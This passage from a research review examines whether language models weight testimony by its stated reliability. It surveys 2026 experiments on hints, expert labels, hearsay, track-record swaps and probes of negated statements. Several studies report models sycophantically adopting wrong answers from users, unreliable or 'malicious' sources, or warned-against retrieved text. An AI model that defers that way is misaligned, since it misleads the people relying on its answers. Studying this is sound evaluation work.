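Both models moved away from an option when a hint said it was wrong, but not when they had to infer this from a predictor's reliability. The hint that a professor thinks "the answer is not (X)" changed the log-odds of X by −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. A predictor with 0% accuracy rules out the option it picks just as firmly, but its pick changed that option's log-odds by +2.0 in Qwen and +1.7 in Gemma.

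The denials don't measure the interaction between reliability and agreement, because the prompt didn't state the professor's accuracy. Measuring it would require predictors with different stated accuracies that deny options as well as name them. A denial should then have a larger effect as the stated accuracy rises.

A source's motive can also imply that the update should be negative. In another version, the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". If such an actor knows the answer, the option it names must be wrong. The average shift was still positive, at +0.44 in both models, though far smaller than the shift when the hint came from a dog. Shifts varied widely between questions and went in both directions, with standard deviations of 1.08 in Qwen and 1.20 in Gemma. In some of the written reasoning, the model rejected the suggestion because of the actor's motive, and in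 some it treated the suggestion as an instruction.

Explicit warnings had a similar effect. The researchers placed hints from the professor and the dog inside a passage supposedly retrieved from a website, then added a sentence telling the model not to rely on it. The warning reduced the average shift by between 1.0 and 2.0, but left it between 1.0 and 2.1. Cues that a source is unreliable can weaken the model's shift toward a named option without reversing it.

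### Stated accuracy in larger models

Larger models also give more weight to sources that the prompt describes as more accurate. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly. The researchers added a claim supporting a tempting wrong option, made by an independent source described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the wrong option more often as the stated accuracy rose. The prompts asked for only the option letter, which rules out visible reasoning but not hidden reasoning.

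As with Qwen, an additive rule could not produce this trend. But adoption measures only whether the final choice changed, so we can't tell from it whether the models gave each accuracy the right weight.

The experiment also does not test the reversal. Its questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options, so a guesser is right about 10% of the time and even the source with 20% accuracy deserves some trust. If each source's errors fall evenly on the nine wrong options, the Bayesian weights for the three accuracies are all positive, at 0.81, 2.20 and 4.39. A model with no concept of an anti-reliable source could therefore still show the correct trend.

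Two results suggest that the models adopted claims because they treated them as evidence rather than out of politeness. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. A false claim from the user also had about the same effect when the prompt said that only a private grader would see the answer.

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave more weight to a trustworthy source than to the user, but they differed greatly in how readily they adopted any suggestion. On a mix of questions that they had initially answered correctly and incorrectly, Opus 5 adopted the suggested answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a trustworthy source. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

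### Expert labels when the source agrees or disagrees

Under Bayes' rule, a source's reliability should strengthen the effect of its agreement as well as its disagreement. Tang and Lin (2026) tested both in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*. They first asked a model a yes-or-no question about an excerpt from medical research, science or a contract. In a second prompt, they gave the model another assistant's answer and asked it to reconsider, in some versions adding that this assistant specialised in the subject. The model had to begin its reply with Yes or No and give its reasoning afterwards.

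Here the claim being judged is the model's own first answer. If the expert label acts as reliability should, it will make the model reverse that answer more often when the assistant disagrees and less often when the assistant agrees. The interaction is the difference between the label's effects in these two cases.

| Model | Label's effect on reversals when the assistant disagrees (points) | When it agrees | Difference | 95% interval |
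|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +8.0 | −10.2 | 18.3 | 11.0 to 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | +6.8 | −4.8 | 11.6 | 6.8 to 16.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 2.2 to 6.8 |
| Grok-4.5 | +2.8 | −0.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 to 6.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +2.4 | −0.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 to 4.4 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | −0.8 | −2.4 | 1.6 | −1.2 to 4.4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −2.6 to 2.6 |
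| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −3.0 to 2.2 |

The label made Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.6-terra abandon their answers more often when the expert disagreed and keep them more often when the expert agreed. An additive rule cannot produce effects with opposite signs, and converting percentages to log-odds would not remove them. This is the clearest behavioural evidence against the hypothesis, although GPT-5.6-terra may have reasoned without showing it. Tang and Lin left reasoning effort at the provider's default in a later run of the same model.

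The evidence from GPT-4o-mini, Grok-4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B is weaker. Their intervals exclude zero, but nearly all of the label's effect appears when the assistant disagrees. A model seldom abandons an answer that another assistant has just confirmed, so an additive push towards reversal could have no visible effect under agreement and still appear under disagreement. In the last four models, the label had little effect whether the assistant agreed or disagreed. These models may have multiplied reliability and agreement correctly after treating "specialized" as weak evidence about reliability, or they may have ignored the label.

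This difference is the right measure here because the signed product predicts roughly equal deference in both conditions. Tang and Lin caution that the difference mixes general deference to experts with any special effect of disagreement, so they prefer the sum of the two effects. The sum is zero when the label makes a model follow the source equally often in both conditions. Llama-3.1-8B's sum is −2.2 points (interval −8.2 to 3.8), which is consistent with equal deference.

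A label could also push a model towards Yes or No regardless of what the source says. The main experiment, on 1,989 questions, offers a check on this because the assistant always contradicted the model's first answer, saying No when the model had answered Yes and Yes when it had answered No. In Gemini-2.0-Flash, the label made switches from Yes to No less common by 4.1 points and switches from No to Yes more common by 2.8 points. Both changes favour Yes, as if the label had an effect independent of the source's claim, which is how an additive rule would behave.

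The other four models in that experiment did not show this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, the label raised switches to No by 4.2 points and switches to Yes by 8.7. It also raised both kinds of switch in GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Claude-Sonnet-4, though Claude's increase in switches to No was too small to distinguish from chance. Llama-3.1-8B is the best case for a signed product because, taken with the results under agreement, the label pushes it toward the source's answer whether that answer is Yes or No, and whether or not the model already shares it.

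For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Tang and Lin also measured movement towards the opposite answer in a score close to log-odds. A bare request to reconsider moved the models by 0.17 and 0.21, respectively. Anonymous disagreement moved them by 1.15 and 3.59, and expert disagreement by 1.68 and 5.40. After the effect of the bare request is subtracted, Llama's movement after expert disagreement would suit an expert who is about 82% reliable, and Mistral's would suit one who is more than 99% reliable. Reversal rates can understate the size of an update. Mistral reversed only 18% of its answers after expert disagreement, compared with 23% for Llama, because Mistral usually started much further from the boundary between Yes and No.

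Other descriptions of the expert also had the expected effect. Adding "but they may be wrong" reduced reversals in all five models tested, and saying that the expert had answered similar questions correctly increased them. Claude-Sonnet-4 reversed 1.4% of its answers after disagreement from the fallible expert, 7.8% after the plain expert and 8.8% after the expert with a good record. Since every case involved disagreement, these results could reflect either a product of reliability and agreement or a greater readiness to reconsider.

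Prompt length also complicates the experiments above, because the number of filler sentences in the prompts varied between conditions. A stricter test removed the filler and gave the anonymous and expert assistants identical arguments. The expert label still raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three proprietary models and by an average of 2.0 points in four newer ones. This confirms that the label matters, but the test did not include agreement, so it can't show whether the label's effect has the right sign when the expert agrees.

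### The sign of the evidence without its size

A model could also combine two signs correctly but ignore how strong the evidence is. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found this pattern when they asked models whether to use a tool in a physical situation. They gave each question a score for how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal:

score = |state| − |state + change made by the tool|

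A very dry room has a state of −2 and a dangerously wet one a state of +3. A humidifier that adds 2 steps of moisture scores +2 in the dry room and −2 in the wet one. An industrial dehumidifier that removes 3 steps scores −3 in the dry room and +3 in the wet one. The correct answer is Yes if the score is positive. The correct tool differs between the two rooms, so an additive rule could not get all four cases right.

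The researchers tested 21 models with reasoning switched off for which they could locate the switch from No to Yes well enough to compare them. The rate of Yes answers jumped between scores of −1 and 0, significantly in 19 of the models, and was flat on either side. No model answered Yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1.

The jump should have come between 0 and +1, since a score of 0 means the tool leaves the situation no better. All the questions with this score involved a slight overshoot, such as a tool that turns a slightly dry room into a slightly wet one. The models accepted these tools about as often as helpful ones.

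These direct answers show that a single pass through a model can combine two signs, at least in familiar settings. But a model may have already learned that humidifiers suit dry rooms, in which case it didn't need to multiply the signs. It can't rely on a learned association like this for testimony from an unfamiliar source, because the prompt has to supply the source's record.

Ignoring the size of the score was not necessarily a mistake in this task, since the correct answer is Yes for every positive score. It would be a mistake with testimony, because the model would respond equally to supporting reports from sources with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, even if it distinguished support from opposition. The experiment did not vary the reliability of any source, so it does not show whether models make this mistake with testimony.

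### How the question changes the update

The wording of a question can affect a model's answer. Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where No means the model should use it. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B had seemed reluctant to use tools, but the reversed questions showed that most of this reluctance was a preference for the word No. The other twelve models were still reluctant after the researchers corrected for this preference.

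*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) varied the wording of the evidence and the format of the answer. The models estimated the probability of a hypothesis about an everyday scene, then estimated it again after reading a new sentence that either strengthened or weakened it. For instance, news of a water-splashing festival makes rain a less likely explanation for wet ground. The prompt introduced the new sentence either as something else the model had learned or with "Someone said that".

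Jhang measures movement as half the difference between the estimates after strengthening sentences and those after weakening sentences. Subtracting the movement for hearsay from the movement for facts therefore gives half the double difference across reliability and agreement, on the probability scale. This is one of the few experiments that vary both reliability and agreement.

In all 15 combinations of model and access method, the estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. In 13 of them, the estimates moved reliably less, by 2.0 to 8.9 points, when the evidence was hearsay from an anonymous speaker, as multiplying reliability by agreement requires. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where hearsay reduced the movement by 0.9 points, and Qwen3.5-4B, where it slightly increased the movement. Jhang makes no claim about whether the models moved by the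 right amount, because the dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the estimate.

Besides shrinking updates, hearsay caused more estimates to move in the wrong direction in the seven combinations that ran locally or through command-line tools. Jhang concludes that models do more than discount hearsay in proportion. A listener might take "Someone said that" as a hint that the sentence is false, which would justify some of these reversals. Noise could explain others, since Jhang collected the estimates before and after the new sentence in separate calls, and noise can reverse a smaller true change more easily.

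When a model gives a single estimate, it often chooses 0% or 100%, so the estimate can't move any further in that direction. Jhang therefore also asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them. This reduced the share of answers at the extremes by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points, but it usually also reduced the measured movement, by as much as 13.7 points.

The format could have a larger effect than the reliability of the evidence. On 120 scenes, hearsay reduced how far a locally run Qwen3-8B moved its estimates by 1.7 points, while asking for five estimates reduced it by 6.7. When the same model was run over the internet, the reductions were 3.8 and 9.0 points. A weak interaction measured in one format may therefore differ in size in another.

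The local Qwen3-8B answered with reasoning switched off, so its single estimates are direct answers. It showed a reduction of 2.0 points for hearsay across all 240 scenes. Some of the other combinations, such as models run through command-line coding tools, may have used hidden reasoning.

### Which rule fits the answers?

No single rule accounts for all of these results, and the same model can show signs of more than one.

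| Pattern | Reasoning before the answer? | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma moves towards the named option by nearly the same amount at every stated accuracy (*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*) | written | additive rule |
| The expert label pushes Gemini-2.0-Flash towards Yes, whatever the expert says (Tang and Lin) | none written | additive rule |
| Qwen's shift grows with accuracy above 25%, at about a quarter of the Bayesian rate (*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*) | written | weak product plus a fixed pull |
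| Models adopt more claims as stated accuracy rises from 20% to 90% (Shapira and colleagues) | none written | product of unknown strength |
| The expert label strengthens both support and opposition in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.6-terra (Tang and Lin) | none written; possibly hidden in GPT-5.6-terra | product of unknown strength |
| Hearsay narrows the gap between strengthening and weakening evidence (Jhang) | none in Qwen3-8B; possibly hidden in others | weak product |
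| Qwen and Gemma move towards sources that are always wrong or malicious (*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*) | written | neither |
| Models follow the sign of the evidence and ignore its size (Dong and colleagues) | none | neither |

Qwen's shift rose slightly as stated accuracy fell from 25% to 1%, which doesn't fit a weak product well. A strong fixed pull could outweigh a weak product and move Qwen towards a source that is always wrong, but the shift would still have fallen with accuracy. Qwen's rule seems to work only for sources that are better than chance.

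The models failed differently on the tool questions, where they behaved as if they had combined the signs of reliability and agreement but ignored their sizes. An additive rule cannot produce the correct signs, but a product that used the weight of the evidence would normally make an uncertain model more willing to say Yes as the score rose.

The strict form of the hypothesis predicts that reliability will not change the effect of agreement in direct answers. Llama-3.1-8B's response to the expert label and Qwen3-8B's response to hearsay both contradict this. A narrower version is consistent with these results, in which models respond to verbal signs of credibility but fail to turn a stated accuracy into a weight of the right size and sign. The best evidence for it comes from two models with about 2 billion parameters, which failed even though they had the chance to work out the answer in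 writing, so the limits of a direct answer can't be the only cause. The models may not have registered the stated accuracy, or they may have registered it but not used it.

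## Can models identify the ingredients and still leave them out of the answer?

A wrong answer shows a failure to combine reliability with agreement only if the model knew both. Several studies therefore use one prompt to test whether the model knows an ingredient and another, built from the same material, to test whether it uses that ingredient in a judgment.

### Naming the better source and following it

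*What Counts as Evidence?* makes the most direct comparison. In its fictional scenarios, two sources disagree about a fact with two possible values, such as whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. The prompt gives eight earlier reports from each source and the results of later checks. One source was right seven times and the other four. In separate prompts, the researchers ask the model which source was right more often and which value the evidence better supports. They then swap the two sources' track records and leave the current reports unchanged.

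The swap measures the interaction between reliability and agreement. An additive rule would give the same answer before and after the swap, because both prompts contain the same two records and the same two claims. The source with four correct reports has a Bayesian weight of zero, and the source with seven has a weight of log 7, or 1.95. The swap should therefore change the log-odds by 3.89, which is the double difference for reliabilities of 7/8 and 1/2. If nothing else favours either value, the probability of the value backed by the newly better source rises from 12.5% to 87.5%. A model that picks the more probable value would reverse its choice in every scenario, giving a swap effect of 100 points.

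The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. It leaves out two small Qwen models that often broke the required answer format.

| Model | Reasoning | Names the better source (%) | States a source's record correctly (%) | Swap effect on the choice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | off | 87.2 | 46.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | off | 99.2 | 70.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | off | 99.7 | 75.8 | 4.0 |
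| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 99.5 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | off | 48.8 | 16.5 | 4.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | off | 75.8 | 28.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | provider's default | 100.0 | 94.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | provider's default | 98.8 | 87.1 | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | provider's default | 100.0 | 94.6 | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | provider's default | 100.0 | – | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | provider's default | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

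The three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters almost always name the better source, but hardly ever change their choice when the records swap places. Qwen3.5-27B's effect is still 0.7 points in the scenarios where it named the better source correctly both before and after the swap. InternVL3.5-8B's effect, however, rises from 4.7 to 13.8 points under the same restriction (95% interval 3.4 to 27.6), so not identifying the better source probably accounts for part of its failure.

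All the swap effects above 10 points come from models that may have reasoned before answering. The models that certainly answered directly are probably smaller too, so the benchmark can't show whether reasoning or size explains the larger effects.

The same benchmark also varies three features of the evidence in a two-by-two-by-two design: whether both sources have been right seven times in eight or four times in eight, whether the evidence identifies the object fully or only in part, and whether the reports rest on separate observations or a shared one. Agreement does not vary, so this design can't measure the signed product, but it does test a related interaction between reliability and independence. If the sources are only guessing, separate observations are worth no more than a shared one, so independence should matter only when the sources have good records.

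Grok 4.3 came close to this. Independence changed its choices by about 32 points when the sources had good records and by 5 when they had been right half the time. For GPT-5.4 the figures were about 74 and 67, so corroboration from guessers affected its choices almost as much as corroboration from good sources. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the reverse pattern, with 36 points for good sources and 74 for guessers. Good records may already have settled many of its choices, leaving fewer for independence to change, but that does not justify a 74-point response to guessers. Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by 8 to 9 points in both cases. The interaction between reliability and quality was indistinguishable from zero in every model tested for it.

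### Does asking create the knowledge?

A model has to count to say which source was right more often. It isn't asked to count in the question about the binder, so it may never work out the records when answering. In that case, a correct answer to the question about records would show that the model can work them out when asked, but not that it had them available when it made its choice.

Two further experiments in *What Counts as Evidence?* help test this objection. One added the exact counts to the prompt. The swap effect rose from 0.3 to 21.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.7 to 23.0 in Qwen3.6-27B, although irrelevant text alone raised the effect in Qwen3.6-27B to 9.0. The objection is therefore partly right about these two models, which had not been making full use of records they could have counted. The effect stayed at 0.0 in Qwen3.8-27B.

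The other experiment, on 500 scenarios, restated the relevant facts just before the final question, which should help if an ingredient had failed to reach the final token. The swap effect rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Presenting the same facts as a structured record made little further difference. When the researchers added a general rule telling the model to consider each source's record and the quality, independence and timing of the evidence, the effects reached 64.4 and 65.0 points. Both models answered with only a letter, so they can make the effect of a claim depend on its source's record without writing out their reasoning, but they mostly do not unless told to. In Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never rose above 0.6 points, even with the facts restated and the rule added.

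*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models predict better when the prompt states an ingredient they have already inferred. The study covers seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and reads their answers from the probabilities of the option letters. In one task, the prompt describes four types of film viewer by their average ratings, then gives 50 ratings by a new viewer, with the film titles hidden. The model gives probabilities for the viewer's type and for the rating the viewer would give another film. In a second version, the rating question also names the type that the model considers most probable. The model could have worked this out from the ratings alone, yet the hint improved some models' predictions, though the gains were modest and uneven.

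A medical task in the same benchmark is closer to weighing testimony. A patient describes symptoms accurately, exaggerates them, plays them down or insists on a self-diagnosis, and the model judges how urgent the case is. The model can use the patient's style to decide which way to correct the report. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the true style a probability of about 80%. Stating the inferred style in the prompt reduced the error in urgency for several medium-sized and large models, but better recognition of the style did not reliably lead to better judgments of urgency.

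If the hint helps, the model may have already inferred the style but left it out of its judgment, or it may not have inferred the style until someone asked. If the hint doesn't help, the model may have ignored it, or the hint may have been wrong.

The objection no longer holds if the model writes down the ingredients before it gives its judgment. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had four models do this as fact-checkers. The test used 150 claims that AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, labels as having conflicting evidence. For "face masks cause hypoxia", for example, the evidence refutes the claim for healthy people but adds a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The models could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient, and they were told in the prompt not to reduce a conflict to one side. The ingredient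 here is whether each piece of evidence agrees with the claim, and the test did not vary reliability.

Xu first collected verdicts with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Xu then asked each model, in a fresh prompt, whether the evidence contained both material support and material opposition, and required a quoted passage for each. In a separate experiment, the models listed the supporting and opposing items before giving a verdict.

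| Model | One-sided verdicts on 150 conflicting claims | Of these, conflict recognised in a fresh prompt | One-sided verdicts after listing the evidence | Of these, model had listed opposing items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 29 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 28 | 33 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | test invalid | 58 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | test invalid | 37 | 13 |

In a fresh prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 identified the conflict in nearly two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly given a one-sided verdict. They reported a conflict in only 8% and 12% of the claims on which a one-sided verdict was correct and they had given one, so they were not simply agreeing with the question. The prompt failed a validation check for the other two models, because they found two-sided evidence in little more than half of the claims they had themselves labelled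 as conflicting.

The lists are stronger evidence, because the opposing items were in the model's own text when it gave the verdict. But gpt-oss-120b listed nothing against its verdict in 31 of 58 cases, and Mistral Small 4 in 24 of 37. For those two models, failing to find the opposing evidence was more common than leaving it out of the verdict.

### A ranking is not a weight

A model needs to know less to name the better source than to weigh it. In a separate test in *What Counts as Evidence?*, Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly 99% of the time but gave both counts correctly only 54.5% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B gave both counts correctly 36.2% of the time. Small counting errors matter because reading seven correct reports as six cuts the weight from 1.95 to 1.10. When two records were equal, Qwen3.5-27B never identified them as equal, although this was one of the options.

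But a ranking should have been enough to produce a swap effect, because a model that always followed the better source would reverse its choice even if it could not identify how much better that source was. The objection therefore does little to explain the Qwen models' results. It applies more to GPT-6 Sol, whose perfect reversal does not show that it used the right weight. GPT-5.4 most clearly identified the values. It stated the records correctly 94.8% of the time, but the swap changed its choice by only 6.3 points.

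A model has to estimate a real source's reliability from what it learned in training, because real sources don't come with a record of eight checked reports. It can go wrong by misjudging the source or by ignoring its own judgment. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these faults in 13 models. They asked questions with numerical answers, such as the share of Americans who held some opinion in 1973. They then told the model that a named news site, one of 132 with published reliability ratings, gave a particular answer, and asked for a new estimate.

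When the models replied with only a number, the size of their revisions barely correlated with the site's reliability (a rank correlation of about 0.03). The correlation with the site's popularity was also weak, but about twice as large. In another version, the models had instructions to move their estimates further for more reliable sources. They first rated the site's reliability from 0 to 1, then wrote a rationale and gave a new estimate.

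| Comparison when the model rates the source first | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's rating and published rating | 0.41 |
| Size of revision and model's rating | 0.46 |
| Size of revision and published rating | 0.089 |

These correlations suggest that both faults are large, although they don't show how much of the error comes from each. If the models had applied their own ratings perfectly, the correlation between their revisions and the published ratings would have been about 0.41. If the models had started with perfect ratings but applied them as loosely as they applied their own, it would have been about 0.46.

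The correlation of 0.46 probably overstates how much the models used reliability. They rated each site after seeing its claim, so an implausible claim could have both lowered the rating and made the model revise less. Even a Bayesian's revisions would not correlate perfectly with reliability, because they also depend on how far the claim is from the earlier estimate. Ashkinaze and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing revisions for the same question and the same distortion of the true answer. In the version without ratings, the more reliable site produced the larger revision in 51% to 52% of pairs, counting ties as half.

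In the film task, Samanta and colleagues can compare both the ingredient, a model's estimate of the viewer's type, and its rating prediction with exact Bayesian probabilities. They score each by the share of probability that would have to move to match the Bayesian answer, so lower is better. Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and Qwen 14B estimated the viewer's type most accurately, scoring 45 to 51, but predicted ratings least accurately, scoring 53 to 66. Llama 3B scored 61 for the type and 28 for the rating.

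This apparent failure to use the ingredient rests on a comparison that is not quite fair. The prompt gave only the average ratings for each type, while the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of ratings. A large model that used the type correctly could therefore score badly by confidently predicting that type's average rating.

### What the final answer can hide

A choice shows which option a model favours but not how strongly. In the binder scenarios, a trusted record gave one of the two values at 10:00, the question concerns 14:00, and the current evidence in the swap test only partly identifies the object. A model might therefore reasonably favour one value so strongly that swapping the sources' records changes its log-odds but not its choice. Such a strong preference is less plausible for Qwen3.5-27B, because the order of the text changed its choices by 43.7 points in related prompts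 about the same scenarios.

A one-sided fact-checking verdict on mixed evidence breaks the labelling instruction, but it doesn't show that the model failed to weigh the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, mixed evidence can still favour one side, because one strong item can outweigh two weak ones. A model that weighted each item by its reliability might therefore list both weak items and still reach a one-sided verdict. The dataset's labels may also be wrong for some claims, since Xu did not complete a planned human check of them.

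The models may give some of these verdicts because they tend to avoid neutral labels. They also gave one-sided verdicts on 9–29% of the AVeriTeC claims labelled as having insufficient evidence. With a prompt that only named the four labels, one-sided verdicts on the conflicting claims rose from 21–48% to 59–64%. The instructions strongly affected how the models used the evidence, as the added rule did in the binder scenarios.

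| Test | Ingredient available when the model answers? | More than a ranking or direction? | Graded answer? | Direct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record swap (*What Counts as Evidence?*) | uncertain | no | no | yes in the Qwen and InternVL models |
| Record swap with counts appended (*What Counts as Evidence?*) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Rating the source first (Ashkinaze and colleagues) | yes | yes, but the claim may affect the rating | yes | no |
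| Naming the inferred viewer type (Samanta and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Recognising conflict in a fresh prompt (Xu) | uncertain | no | no | reasoning off or minimal |
| Listing the evidence first (Xu) | yes | no | no | no |

Only the film task avoids all four problems, but it involves no signed product, and its hints may name the wrong type. Among the tests that do measure the interaction, the swap with counts appended comes closest to the hypothesis. Qwen3.8-27B was given both counts and could name the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap changed none of its choices. Its choices were not fixed in general, since the timing of the reported events changed them by 44 points in other prompts. However, the researchers recorded only which value the model chose. If the swap moved its log-odds by close to 3.89 without changing their sign, the model did combine the ingredients.

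## Is the combined value missing from the hidden states, or present and misread?

If a model's answers show no interaction between reliability and agreement, the model may never have combined them, or it may have combined them and then misread the result. Laubrock comes closest to separating these possibilities, in a study of six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The study compares each base model (the model before assistant training) with its trained version. It mainly tests whether models can tell if a person or an AI wrote a German text, but also whether they can tell if a statement is true or a hotel review is genuine. Its test on negated statements has the form of a signed product, although the study does not vary the reliability of any source and Laubrock does not state the hypothesis that models represent both factors without multiplying them.

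### Negation as a signed product

"The city of Bokaro is not in China" contains a core statement, that Bokaro is in China, and a negation. Let the core statement count as +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and let polarity be −1 if the sentence contains "not" and +1 otherwise. Then

truth of the sentence = polarity × truth of the core statement

Bokaro is in India, so both factors are −1 and the sentence is true. An additive rule can't reproduce this, because "not" reverses the effect of the core fact instead of adding an effect of its own. "Not" works like a source that is always wrong, so the task tests whether a model gets the sign of a product right, but not whether it gives a source with reliability 0.6 less weight than one with reliability 0.9.

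Laubrock used 748 pairs of negated statements, each pair having one true and one false statement. The models answered "True" or "False" directly, and their score was the log-odds between the two words. A probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers.

Two measures describe how well a set of scores separates true statements from false ones. The AUC is the ranking score that Jayabahu used, here the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, with 0.5 as chance. The other measure, d′, restates the AUC in standard deviations:

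d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The value of d′ is zero at chance and negative if the ranking is reversed. With 748 pairs, the maximum is 4.54, for a perfect ranking.

| Model | Probe, base model (d′) | Answers, base model (d′) | Answers after assistant training (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
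| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |

The probes ranked the statements perfectly in every base model (AUC 1), but the answers of OLMo 2 and Apertus did not. OLMo 2's d′ of 0.80 is equivalent to an AUC of 0.71. Apertus's d′ of −0.88 is equivalent to 0.27, so its log-odds of "True" were usually higher for the false statement than for the true one. Both models answered "False" to almost everything, but this bias can't explain Apertus's reversal because it lowers every statement's score equally.

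The effects were also small in log-odds. In a smaller sample, OLMo 2's log-odds of "True" were on average 0.22 higher for true negated statements than for false ones, while Apertus's were 0.31 lower. After supervised fine-tuning (the first stage of assistant training, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations), true statements scored higher by 3.64 in OLMo 2 and 3.08 in Apertus.

The Gemma 3 models show a similar improvement, but their base versions gave the words "True" and "False" only 18% and 25% of the total probability. Most of the probability went to other words, so a ranking based on these two may be a poor measure of how the models judged the statements.

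The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already ranked the negated statements perfectly, and they ranked affirmative statements about various facts better than chance, with a d′ of 1.94 and 1.61. The effect of the core fact on their answers therefore changed sign when the sentence contained "not". This is an interaction in direct answers, so the strict hypothesis can't hold for every signed product. Negation may be an unusually easy case, though, because "not" is very common in training text and has a fixed meaning, while a witness's track record differs from prompt to prompt.

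### What the perfect probes found

Laubrock concludes from the probes that the combination of fact and negation was available in every model. The test doesn't quite support this, because every statement in the set contained "not", so its truth was always the opposite of its core statement's truth. This is the perfect aliasing that Jayabahu describes. A probe could reach an AUC of 1 without access to the product, by detecting whether the city and the country belong together and reversing the sign.

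Laubrock trained a second, more informative probe on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and then applied it unchanged to the negated ones. A probe that tracks the truth of whole sentences should rank true statements above false ones in both sets. In the base models, this probe ranked the negated statements the wrong way round, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. The direction it learned therefore tracked whether the city and country matched, even when the sentence was negated. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly, with a d′ of +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus.

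These results fit the hypothesis at least as well as a misreading. The base models represented the core fact, but they may not have multiplied it by the polarity until fine-tuning taught them to. Or they could have already held the product in a direction that the second probe never learned. Training a probe on simple and negated statements together, then testing it on new cities, could reveal such a direction if the probe beat the 75% accuracy possible without an interaction.

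The word "not" did affect the base models, however. OLMo 2 and Apertus ranked the simple statements almost perfectly, with a d′ of at least 4.38. If negation had made no difference, they would have ranked the negated statements almost perfectly backwards. Apertus's d′ on the negated statements was only −0.88, so "not" greatly weakened the effect of the core fact without reversing it. In OLMo 2, "not" barely reversed the effect. An additive rule does not explain either result, because a fixed penalty for the word "not" would have left the ranking by core fact intact.

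Weak multiplication would explain both. In Apertus, a simpler account would also explain them: negated sentences are harder to process, and the model loses part of the core fact. OLMo 2's small success also depended on the prompt. The standard prompt puts the question before the statement. With the statement first, OLMo 2's d′ fell to −0.14 and Apertus's to −2.13, so Apertus ranked the false statement above the true one in about 93% of comparisons.

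### Where training repaired the answers

If fine-tuning had changed only the readout, the hidden states for the statement would be much the same before and after fine-tuning. Laubrock tested this by running the same prompts through the base and fine-tuned models and copying hidden states from one to the other, using one layer and a chosen part of the prompt, such as the statement's tokens. If the base model merely misread the statement, it should still misread it after receiving the fine-tuned model's states.

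For OLMo 2, a missing or poorly formed combined value explains the results better than a misread one, despite the paper's title. When the base model received the fine-tuned model's states for the statement at layer 12 of 32, it gained 82% of the improvement that fine-tuning had produced. The base model's later layers were unchanged, so they could use the combined value once it was there. When the statement came before the question, the gain was 75%, which suggests that fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 represents negated sentences regardless of the question.

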